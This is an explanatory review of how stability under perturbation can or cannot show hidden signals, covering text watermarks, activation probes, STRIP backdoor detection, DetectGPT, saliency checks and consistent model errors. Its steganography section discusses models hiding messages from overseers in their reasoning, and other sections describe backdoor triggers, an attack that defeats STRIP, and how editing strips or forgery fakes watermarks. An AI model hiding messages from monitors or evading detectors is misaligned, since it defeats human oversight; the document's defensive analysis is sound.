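# Invariance under perturbation as evidence of hidden signals in model outputs and activations

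## Readouts, hidden signals and perturbations

The text a language model writes, and the numbers it computes while writing it, can carry information that a reader does not notice. That information is a hidden signal if a suitable procedure can recover it. One example is a statistical watermark in a paragraph of prose. Researchers looking for hidden signals often reword the input, crop it, add noise or change its opening. If their detector still returns the same result, they infer that it has found something real. That inference depends on several conditions, and a stable result alone does not establish any of them.

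In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tried to learn from a model's answers alone whether its provider had added a watermark. They asked the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four plural fruit names. The sentence consisted of an opening such as "I bought" and a run of one repeated digit. Suppose a model answers "plums" far more often than the other three fruits, whichever verb opens the sentence. The difficulty is in deciding what that preference shows.

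If a model keeps favouring "plums" when the start of the sentence changes, that alone is very little evidence of a watermark. The kind of watermark Gloaguen and colleagues were testing for would produce this constancy, because the start of the sentence has no effect on it. An ordinary bias towards the word "plums" would produce it too, and they often saw models without a watermark lean towards some of the fruits. Changing the digits is more informative, because it can change the favourite fruit of a watermarked model but should make little difference to an unmarked one. Even this contrast can mislead. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, found that naming a digit in the instruction shifted the fruit choices of a small model that had no watermark.

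### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more. Given the text so far, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities, giving token k the probability exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i), where l_k is its logit and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A program then samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

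Small changes to logits can change probabilities a lot. If the four fruits have equal logits and no other word is possible, each has a probability of 25%. Adding 2 to the logit of "plums" raises its probability to about 71%, since e² is roughly 7.4 and 7.4 / (7.4 + 3) ≈ 0.71.

A model computes its logits by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. People who use a model through a website never see the activations, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record them.

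### Watermarks with a secret key

A text watermark alters the choice of the next token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the program puts the preceding token and a secret key through a hash function, which scrambles its input but always gives the same output for the same input. The result seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, with a chosen share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. The program then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and samples as usual. Only someone who has the key can rebuild the lists.

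Green tokens accumulate over a whole passage. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of that without the watermark is about 6 in 100 trillion. However, the watermark works only where more than one next token is plausible. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so much more likely than the alternatives that boosting them changes almost nothing.

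SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, developed at Google DeepMind, replaces the boost with a tournament:

1. The program hashes the last four tokens together with the key to get a seed.
2. From the seed it computes m scores for each candidate token, every one of them 0 or 1.
3. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's own next-token probabilities, so with m = 3 there are eight, possibly with repeats.
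4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the token with the higher first score goes through, and ties fall to chance.
5. The winners meet again under the second score, and so on, until one token is left. That token becomes the next piece of text.

Suppose "plums" and "limes" are equally likely, and "plums" has a score of 1 while "limes" has a score of 0. After one round, "limes" can win only if both draws were "limes", which happens a quarter of the time, so the chance of "plums" rises from 50% to 75%. Under another seed, the scores are just as likely to be the other way round, so each fruit keeps its 50% chance when averaged over seeds. A tournament with two competitors per match therefore preserves the model's word frequencies on average, but someone with the key can still detect a pattern by checking whether the chosen tokens have unusually high scores. Dathathri and colleagues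 generally used 30 rounds, and in their standard configuration they left a token unmarked if the tokens before it had already occurred in the same order.

In both schemes, the key and the context (the last few tokens) determine which words the watermark favours. The text before the context, called the prefix, affects the model's own probabilities but not the watermark's preference. Many later tests depend on this property. In the fruit experiment, the digits fill the context and "I bought" is the prefix.

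Watermarks of this sort are now in wide use. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic introduced a version of the same method for new Claude models in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Claude previously chose between such words using an arbitrary random number, and now the key and a few preceding words determine the choice. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, going back to Opus 3. For six of the older ones, the mark may be missing when a user changes the sampling settings.

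The rollout is happening because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, as summarised in the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), obliges providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty began on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market. The code is voluntary. In November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing does not commit a company to one technique, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* described OpenAI's efforts as mostly about images and audio.

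Outsiders can check little of this. Only selected organisations can use Anthropic's detector, and Desyatirikov notes that the company does not disclose how many tokens the context covers or how it manages its keys. Everyone else has to use a presence test, such as the fruit experiment, which checks without the key whether a model's outputs carry a watermark.

### Properties in activations

A signal can be hidden without anyone having planted it. For example, a model's activations may reflect whether a review is favourable, or whether an answer is true, even when the text doesn't show it. Researchers test for such signals by training a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, defines a probe as a classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation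 by a learned weight and adds up the results.

If the probe does well, the property is decodable from the activations, but this only shows a correlation. A probe may score highly because it has memorised which word is which, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. The usual check is to give every word a random label and train the probe again. If it also does well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence about the property. Decodability also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To investigate that, some researchers delete the decodable direction from the activations and measure how much the model's performance changes.

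### Messages in ordinary text

Steganography hides both a message and the fact that it exists. Cryptography only makes a message hard to read, so an observer can still see that someone has encrypted something. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) uses the standard terms "covertext" for the original, message-free text and "stegotext" for the version that contains the message.

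The worry with language models is that a model might pass information to another model, or to itself in its written reasoning, in text that looks harmless to a human overseer. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, see early signs of this ability in current models. For example, models can reason in simple codes when instructed to, though they get worse at it as the task becomes more complex. The evidence from unprompted behaviour is harder to interpret. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded stretch of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether it encodes anything. Unlike a watermark, which its owner can confirm with the key, a suspected message may have no one willing or able to confirm it.

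### Stability, sensitivity and error rates

A readout is the number or label that a detector or probe returns for one input. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, chosen either to leave the supposed signal intact or to remove it. Stability measures how closely the readout stays the same across perturbations, and invariance is the limiting case where it does not change at all. Sensitivity measures how much the readout changes when the supposed signal itself changes or disappears. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees has perfect stability but no sensitivity, so either measurement is of little use without the other.

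*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied probes that separate correct from incorrect answers, using five wordings of each answer. Within the part of the activations that the probes use, the variance was about 243 between wordings of the same answer and about 4,224 between correct and incorrect answers. This is a good result, but the perturbations were gentle, since the new wordings only put phrases such as "To be precise" before the answer. Tougher rewording can have a very different effect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a supposed honesty direction using the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones.

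A readout also needs something to be compared with. The null distribution describes how a test score is distributed when no signal is present. Whoever runs the test sets a threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of signal-free cases that land above it anyway. If the real rate equals the stated one, the test is calibrated. Power is the chance that the test detects a signal that is present. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose a threshold with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 and detected 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. (They call this figure sensitivity, in the older statistical sense of the word.)

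### Four things to perturb

An investigator can edit the finished text, and how much a real signal should change depends on how heavy the edit is. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing and to vanish when someone replaces every word. A detector score that stayed high after a complete rewrite would therefore be a reason to doubt the detector.

Changing the prompt makes the model generate new text, so this perturbation tests whether the signal reappears. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) looked for a watermark in the outputs of a model suspected of having trained on marked data. Detection succeeded with all four prompts, and the paper reasonably concludes that the signal is not specific to one of them. Attributing the result to the watermark also requires running the same procedure on controls, which are cases known or presumed to lack the signal,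 such as models that never saw the marked data.

Researchers with access to the model can perturb its activations directly by adding noise or removing a direction. Paraphrasing a question also changes the activations, but only through the prompt, and it may change many things besides the property of interest.

Unlike the other perturbations, changing the key leaves the text unchanged. The wrong key produces lists or scores unrelated to those used during generation, so the readout should drop to the level of unmarked text. This makes changing the key a clean check of sensitivity, but only for someone who can run the detector with keys of their choice. An uncomfortable consequence, which Nemecek and colleagues observe, is that a provider who gave each customer a separate key could identify the source of a text by seeing which key matches.

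### From stability to a signal: five premises

Desyatirikov describes a presence test as a statistical argument, and adds that a real deployment can make its premises false. The same is true of the wider inference from stability to a hidden signal. Someone observes that a readout stays the same under perturbations that should leave the signal intact, and concludes that the signal is there. The conclusion needs five premises:

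1. Without a signal, the readout would have varied.
2. The test is calibrated.
3. The investigator did not select the test or the result from many.
4. No other cause gives the same stability.
5. No one manufactured the stability.

The plum example fails at the first step, because an unmarked model with a favourite fruit names it just as consistently across different openings. Varying the openings therefore can't distinguish a marked model from an unmarked one.

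Calibration is hardest when nobody can collect examples that certainly lack the signal. Classical methods for detecting steganography compare a suspicious text with a known distribution of texts that have no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is circular for the reasoning of language models, because collecting such texts would require already knowing which texts hide something.

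Selective reporting can make the results of even a perfectly calibrated test misleading. At a false positive rate of 5%, twenty independent tests on signal-free material produce at least one detection about 64% of the time, and a reader who hears only about a detection can't tell that it was selected from twenty tests.

*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) gives an example of the fourth premise failing. The paper tested whether pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction could serve as a watermark. The readout was stable, with the AUC after paraphrasing varying by at most 0.044 across the layers probed in a Llama model and 0.054 in a Qwen model. But a mark located at the altered layer should have been strongest there. A random direction was also about as detectable as a meaningful one, so the detector was responding to a general distortion of the text.

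The last premise concerns deliberate forgery. An attacker who learns enough about a watermark can make an input that the detector accepts although the signal's owner did not produce it. Gloaguen and colleagues list this among the reasons it matters whether outsiders can discover a watermark. A forged passage can keep its high score under cropping and light editing, just as a genuine one can. The pattern is in the text, and the detector may be working as designed, but anyone who concludes that the model wrote the passage is wrong.

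## When stability favours a signal and when it does not

How much a stable readout shows depends on how often the same procedure gives a stable readout when there is no signal. Bayes' rule makes this exact. The likelihood ratio is

P(stable given signal) / P(stable given no signal),

and multiplying the odds of a signal before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 carry a signal, and the readout is stable on 95% of those, or 950. If it is also stable on 40% of the 99,000 texts without a signal, that adds 39,600 stable readouts, and only about 2.3% of all stable readouts come from texts with a signal. If it is instead stable on 0.1% of the texts without a signal, and still on 95% of those with one, there are only 99 false cases and the share rises to about 91%.

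| Signal-free cases with a stable readout | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a signal after a stable readout |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 91% |

A readout that never changes is equally stable with or without a signal, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a signal stays at 1%. If cases without a signal are more stable than cases with one, the ratio is below 1 and stability is evidence against a signal.

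Making a detector more stable on real signals barely changes the chance that a stable readout reflects a signal. In the 40% scenario, raising stability on marked texts from 95% to 100% moves that chance from 2.3% to 2.5%. The result depends mostly on the denominator of the ratio, the rate of stable readouts when there is no signal, which an investigator can only estimate by running many controls. If none of n controls gives a stable readout, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% upper limit). Thirty clean controls are therefore compatible with a rate of almost 10%, which would leave the chance of a signal at about 9%. Supporting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean controls.

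### Why twenty variants can be worth two

Twenty rewordings that all leave a readout unchanged count as twenty separate pieces of evidence for a signal only if their results are independent. Suppose each rewording leaves the readout unchanged in 95% of cases with a signal and 40% of cases without one, a likelihood ratio of 2.375. If the twenty results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 33 million, enough to convince even a very sceptical reader.

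They are almost never independent. The rewordings share most of their content, and the same detector reads them all.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Take K readouts with the same variance σ², where every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ). The average of n independent readouts has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

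With K = 20 and ρ = 0.5, n is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more variants of the same sort hardly helps, because n cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. If ρ were 0.1, n would be about 6.9 for the same twenty variants.

If the twenty rewordings count as 1.9 independent pieces of evidence, their combined likelihood ratio is about 5 rather than 33 million, and a 1% prior rises to about 5%. This conversion is rough because the formula describes the variance of averages, not likelihood ratios, but the size of the correction is realistic. The correlation should be estimated from controls alone. In a mixture of marked and unmarked texts, the watermark would also make the variants agree, and that agreement is no reason to discount them.

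### Robustness analysis and its critics

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about robustness analysis, the practice of obtaining a result in several ways and treating the agreement as support for it. The population biologist Richard Levins defended it in 1966 for mathematical models of animal populations. His slogan, quoted in *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010), was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". These models all contain false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

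*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) took a wider view, in which scientists use several means of detection to triangulate on one object or result. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) sets out the arithmetic behind this. If n methods each mislead independently with probability p, all of them mislead with probability p^n. Three such methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only 0.1% of the time.

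Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models does not make a shared result true if every model is false, and proves nothing if nobody knows whether one of them is true. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that they had misdescribed the argument. In that argument, the models share assumptions C and differ in parts V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result R when combined with each V, and the V's cover every possibility, then C alone implies R. Agreement among the models therefore shows what the result depends on, and observation has to establish whether C is true.

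If a detector still labels a text "marked" after every change of wording, the label must depend on something the changes left alone. That could be a watermark, but it could also be a fault in the detector, since the fault was present in every run.

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw what seemed to be a new structure, the mesosome, inside bacteria. It appeared under both electron and light microscopes, in samples fixed in several ways, and later researchers purified it and tried to work out its function. Most scientists now think it was an artefact. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, trace the error to a shared technique for preparing the samples. A shared weakness doesn't make a conclusion false, however. They also describe the 1944 experiments that indicated genes are made of DNA. All six kinds of evidence depended on the same purification step, so critics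 could reasonably suspect that traces of protein were responsible, but the conclusion was right.

Using unrelated methods does not fully solve the problem either. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder inquiry in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer has blond hair and type A blood, and each trait is found in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others. Either clue alone raises the chance that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to 33%. Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only when the pieces of evidence are independent both among the cases where the hypothesis is true and among those where it is false. Stegenga and Menon admit that their example is contrived, but say that experimenters can seldom know whether this condition holds.

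Schupbach thinks a new test adds support when the favoured hypothesis would lead us to expect the same result again and some surviving rival would lead us to expect a different one. He thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown first studied it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant. He then saw it in other pollens, which ruled out the shape of the original grains as the cause, and in powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were nearly identical, and anyone who had seen one result would have expected the next, but they were still worth doing because each eliminated a rival explanation.

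This criterion fits perturbation tests well. In the fruit experiment, changing the digits can meet it, but changing the opening again can't. In the likelihood ratio, "no signal" covers several rival explanations, and a perturbation is valuable if it makes stability improbable under the most plausible of them.

Philosophers still disagree, mostly about models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account suits laboratory cases such as Brownian motion but argues that it fails for a large class of model-based ones. If several epidemic models all predict that an intervention will end an outbreak, their agreement is a fact about the models. The intervention's real success can't explain that agreement unless we also assume that the models are adequate for the question. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, reports another objection,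 made by McLoone, Orzack and Sober in 2025, that existing accounts treat logical truths as new information. A model's assumptions already determine what it implies, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from deriving it. Lehtinen answers with rules for reasoners who don't already know every consequence of their assumptions, but still concludes that agreement among models needs a link to empirical evidence.

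Perturbing a text and running a detector is an experiment, and each readout is an observation, so the objection about logical truths is weak here. Harris's point about adequacy still applies. She compares the models to a bathroom scale, whose reading is explained by a person's weight only if the scale works. Similarly, a watermark can explain a detector's label only if the detector works.

### Backdoor triggers that survive overlays

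*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for catching backdoors in image classifiers that relies on stability almost exactly as this argument requires. A backdoor, or trojan, is a rule that an attacker trains into a model to make it give the attacker's chosen label whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other images. Gao, Xu and colleagues built a backdoor by adding a small square to the corner of 600 handwritten digits in the training data and labelling all of them 7. The trained model read ordinary digits with 98.86% accuracy and labelled 99.86% of the digits with the square as 7.

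To check an incoming image, STRIP blends it with other images and looks at the model's predictions for the blends. A blend of a clean 8 with a 3 or a 5 should confuse the model. If the 8 carries the trigger, the answer is nearly always 7, whatever the other digit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N clean images at random and blend each with the incoming image. Gao and colleagues mostly used N = 100.
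2. For each blend, take the probabilities y_i that the model gives to the possible labels and compute their entropy, −Σ y_i log₂ y_i, which is zero when the model is certain.
3. Average the entropies over all the blends.
4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

This score measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether it gives them all the same label. A model that gave every blend a different label with complete confidence would also score zero. In the experiments, though, clean images mostly had high entropy and images with a trigger had very low entropy.

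The person running the test can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. They fit a normal distribution to the scores of clean images and put the threshold at, say, its lowest 1%, which sets the false positive rate. On the digits with the square, a 1% false positive rate meant missing 1.85% of the triggered images. Gao and colleagues write that a 1% rate always kept misses below 1%, but this result in their table is an exception. They missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of their tests with small colour photographs and traffic signs, though the true miss rate could still have been about 0.15%.

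For the square, the likelihood ratio is 98.15% divided by 1%, or about 98. If one in a hundred incoming images carried the trigger, a flagged image would have about an even chance of carrying it. This is a strong result for a single test, but it depends on how strongly the images are perturbed. A faint overlay would have left predictions on clean images unchanged too, so the ratio would have been close to 1.

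STRIP can miss triggers whose effect depends on the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor that worked on seven kinds of object, such as birds and cats, with a success rate of 98.2%, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concluded that STRIP appeared ineffective against such triggers if the defender had no examples of them. They also tried to defeat their own method by training a model to give random labels to blends of triggered images. The entropies of clean and triggered images then looked alike, but those of clean images rose above 3.0, which was itself suspicious because the maximum for ten labels is about 3.3. A year later, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) matched the two distributions so that a threshold could no longer separate them. An image with normal entropy may therefore still contain a trigger, though low entropy under heavy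 overlays remains a good reason to suspect one.

### Machine text that loses probability

DetectGPT tries to decide whether a given language model wrote a passage. It also perturbs its input, but it treats stability as evidence that the model did not write the passage. It needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, with no watermark or training examples.

A model builds a passage out of words that it finds probable, so *DetectGPT* (2023) starts from the observation that its writing tends to sit near a local peak of its own probability function. Small rewordings step off the peak, and the probability falls. Human writing has less of a tendency to sit on such peaks. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which describes a successor, divides the original method into three steps: perturb, score and compare. A second model, such as T5, makes slight rewrites of the passage. The suspected model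 then computes the log probability of the original and of each rewrite. The score is the difference,

log p(original) − average of log p(rewrites).

If the original passage has a log probability of −200 and its rewrites average −215, the score is the difference, 15. A large positive score indicates machine text. If the rewrites average −201, the score is 1, and the passage looks more like human writing. A log probability that stays stable under rewriting is therefore evidence that the model did not write the passage.

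The rewrites keep the meaning but change the exact wording, which is supposed to carry the signal. Whether a change is relevant depends on where the signal is supposed to be, so an investigator who assumed that rewording is generally harmless would draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

When it appeared, *DetectGPT* improved the AUC on news articles from several models by more than 0.1 over the best earlier method that also needed no training. Its successor is more efficient because it measures a related quantity from conditional word probabilities instead of scoring whole rewritten passages. The original design scores text with the source model, which is a greater limitation now than it was then. Someone who finds a suspicious essay today usually doesn't know which of many models might have produced it, and may have no access to that model's probabilities. Another model may not be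 a reliable substitute, because text from one model need not be at a probability peak for another.

### Saliency maps and randomised weights

Researchers have found that some saliency maps for image classifiers stayed the same when almost everything about the model changed. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. If such a map highlights the outline of a bird in a photograph, that does not by itself show that the model has learned to recognise birds by their outline.

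Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a saliency map explains a model in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A model's weights store what it has learned, so a map that explains the model ought to change when the weights do. For example, the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂), which measures how strongly the output responds to each input, so different weights give a different explanation.

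The test replaces the trained weights with random ones and draws the maps again. One version randomises the layers one after another until the whole network is random, and another randomises a single layer and leaves the rest unchanged. A companion test trains a new model on the same images with shuffled labels, so that there is nothing sensible to learn, and compares its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, including rank correlation between the pixels.

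According to the review, the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. An edge detector would behave the same way. Its output looks sensible because edges often coincide with objects, and it would look equally sensible if the network's parameters were random. In these cases, a stable map is much more probable if the method fails to explain the model than if it succeeds, so the likelihood ratio is well below 1.

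Later work made the verdict on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contains a single object, the maps for a trained model and a random one may both highlight it, for different reasons. The paper therefore reports a test in which each image contained two objects, and one model was trained to name a shape and another to name a digit. A good map should highlight a different object for each model, and the maps from guided backpropagation did so. This version of the check gave no reason to prefer plain backpropagation to guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also vary with how the weights are randomised.

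So a failed check can mean that the method is poor, or that the map could not have changed on that task. A map that passes responds to the weights but may still be wrong about which pixels mattered, and for ordinary photographs nobody knows the correct map. The check has nevertheless become a normal part of evaluating new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, used the cascade on a new image classifier design and reported low similarity between the maps before and after.

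### False answers that never change

Many methods for catching factual errors in language models treat consistency as a sign of truth. They sample several answers to the same question and flag a possible error if the answers differ. This is reasonable because a model that is guessing will often give different answers, but it fails when the model gives the same false answer each time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer repeatedly. For each question a model got wrong, they compared its top answer with fifteen others sampled with some randomness. If all sixteen meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent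 errors stayed level or rose slightly as models grew.

Consistency can become weaker evidence of correctness as models get better. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent ones, and a larger model makes 5 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent ones. The share of errors that are consistent rises from 25% to 67%. Even if correct answers were always consistent, the likelihood ratio in favour of a consistent answer being correct would fall from 4 to 1.5. A user would still be right to trust the larger model more, because it makes fewer errors overall. The models that Tan and colleagues tested are no longer current, so the frequencies may be different today.

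Their next experiment compared detectors. One of them, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, it separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Tan and colleagues had selected these errors for being perfectly consistent, so semantic entropy had almost no inconsistency to detect. Other detectors also did worse on these errors. The AUC of a probe trained on the model's activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79, even though the probe doesn't use repeated samples.

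Sampling again changes the random draws but not the weights, so if the weights encode a misconception, every sample will reflect it, much as every microscope showed a mesosome in a badly prepared sample. A different model provides a better check. Of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUC for self-consistent errors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.79 to 0.87. This gain is worthwhile, but models that learned from similar data can share misconceptions, and agreement between them would not reveal those.

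Consistency can also hide uncertainty when there is no single right answer. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions with two or more correct answers. The models tended to give the same answer even when the speaker in the prompt or the length of the sequence changed, but they usually still gave considerable probability to the alternatives, which the chosen answers alone did not show.

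### Combining stability with sensitivity

The saliency maps that survived randomisation were stable but not sensitive, like the stuck thermometer. A readout that shifts under every change is no better, because if it drops when a signal is removed, it could be reacting to the disturbance rather than to the loss of the signal. A valid test therefore requires the readout to stay stable under changes that are irrelevant to the supposed signal and to respond to changes that are relevant.

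Combining stability with sensitivity to a targeted change can give much stronger evidence than stability alone. In the earlier example, a readout survives irrelevant rewording in 95% of cases with a signal and 40% of cases without one. Suppose that a change that should remove the signal makes the readout drop in 90% of cases with a signal and 2% of cases without one. If the two results are independent among cases with a signal, and also among cases without one, the combined likelihood ratio is 2.375 × 45, or about 107. A 1% prior then rises to about 52%, compared with 2.3% for stability alone. Schupbach notes that Brownian motion likewise persisted across different containers and lighting but changed with particle size and the temperature of the liquid. A molecular explanation has to account for both the persistence and the changes.

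The assumption that a change is irrelevant is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong. Blending in another picture did not disrupt most of the triggers that Gao and colleagues tested, but it could disrupt a trigger that worked only on certain kinds of object. They noticed the problem because they had planted the trigger themselves and knew which images contained it. Setting a threshold from clean images alone would not have revealed it.

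## Calibrating the score of a keyed watermark detector

Someone who holds a watermark's key can calculate how often unmarked text should reach a given score. For the green-list scheme, the calculation starts from a writer who knows nothing about the key. Each token then has a probability γ of being green, where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If the tokens are also independent of each other, the number of green tokens G in a text of T tokens follows a binomial distribution with mean γT and variance Tγ(1 − γ). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the detector's score:

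z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

For long unmarked texts, this score roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so about 3 in 100,000 should exceed z = 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose.

In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 128, the score is 28 / 7.07 = 3.96, just under the threshold. The probability of a score this high by chance is 3.8 in 100,000 under the normal approximation and 4.6 in 100,000 under the exact binomial distribution.

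A similar formula works for SynthID-Text, whose simplest detector averages the 0-or-1 scores of all T tokens over all m tournament rounds. Unmarked text should average 0.5. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) derive the threshold for a 1% false positive rate as 0.5 + 2.326 / (2√(mT)) in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*. With 200 tokens and 30 rounds, the threshold is only 0.515, because the formula treats the passage as 6,000 independent coin flips.

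### What a score that survives editing adds

Suppose an editor who doesn't know the key rewrites the second half of the 200-token passage. On average, half of the new tokens are green, so the rewritten part loses its surplus of green tokens. About 14 of the 28 surplus tokens remain, and the expected score falls to 14 / 7.07, or about 1.98.

Scattered edits do more damage, because each token also helps set the green list for the next one. If the editor replaces each token with probability δ, a pair of neighbouring tokens survives with probability (1 − δ)². Replacing half the tokens at random therefore leaves a quarter of the surplus and an expected score of about 1. Li-Chen and Kim (2026), in *ChainMark*, derive the same factor for their own watermark and calculate that replacing 29.3% of tokens at random halves the signal. SynthID-Text uses four tokens of context, so five tokens in a row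 have to survive. Replacing one token in five at random would leave about 33% of positions intact.

Once the colours in the original are known, a score that survives editing adds no further evidence for the watermark. The scores of edited copies then have the same distribution with or without a watermark, so their likelihood ratio is 1. If a person wrote the passage and the 128 green tokens were luck, rewriting half of it would again leave an expected score of 1.98, since the untouched pairs keep their colours under the same key.

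Fresh text from the same model does add evidence, because a chance excess of green tokens in one passage gives no reason to expect an excess in the next. If another 200 tokens also contain 128 green ones, the pooled count is 256 out of 400 and the score rises to 5.6.

Editing tests can still measure a detector's power. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to rewrite watermarked passages to try to remove the mark. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector still usually found the mark once it had about 800 tokens. Paraphrases tend to reuse short runs of the original wording, and those runs keep their green tokens. A provider can use such tests to estimate how often editing would hide a genuine mark, but they don't help decide whether a particular suspicious passage has one.

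### Why repeated phrases cause false positives

The calculation above assumes that tokens turn green independently, which isn't true of real text because the same context and key always produce the same green list. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned in their original paper that repetitive human text could trigger the detector this way.

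Repeated token pairs can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose one pair, such as the line break and bullet in a list, accounts for 20 of the 200 scored positions, and the other 180 pairs are all different. With γ = 0.5, half of the keys make the repeated pair green, which gives the text 20 green tokens. The text then needs 109 more from the other 180 positions to exceed z = 4, which happens about 0.29% of the time. Across all keys, the real false positive rate is about 0.15%, or roughly 45 times the stated rate.

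Early experiments were too small to reveal such errors. Researchers typically checked about 500 unmarked texts, and at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a sample that size would produce an average of 0.015 false positives. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) scored 100,000 Wikipedia texts under ten keys, giving a million results for each setting. The real false positive rates were much higher than the stated ones. In one unmarked article about a genus of insects, repeated line breaks produced a score that, according to the formula, should occur by chance in only one of 10²¹ texts.

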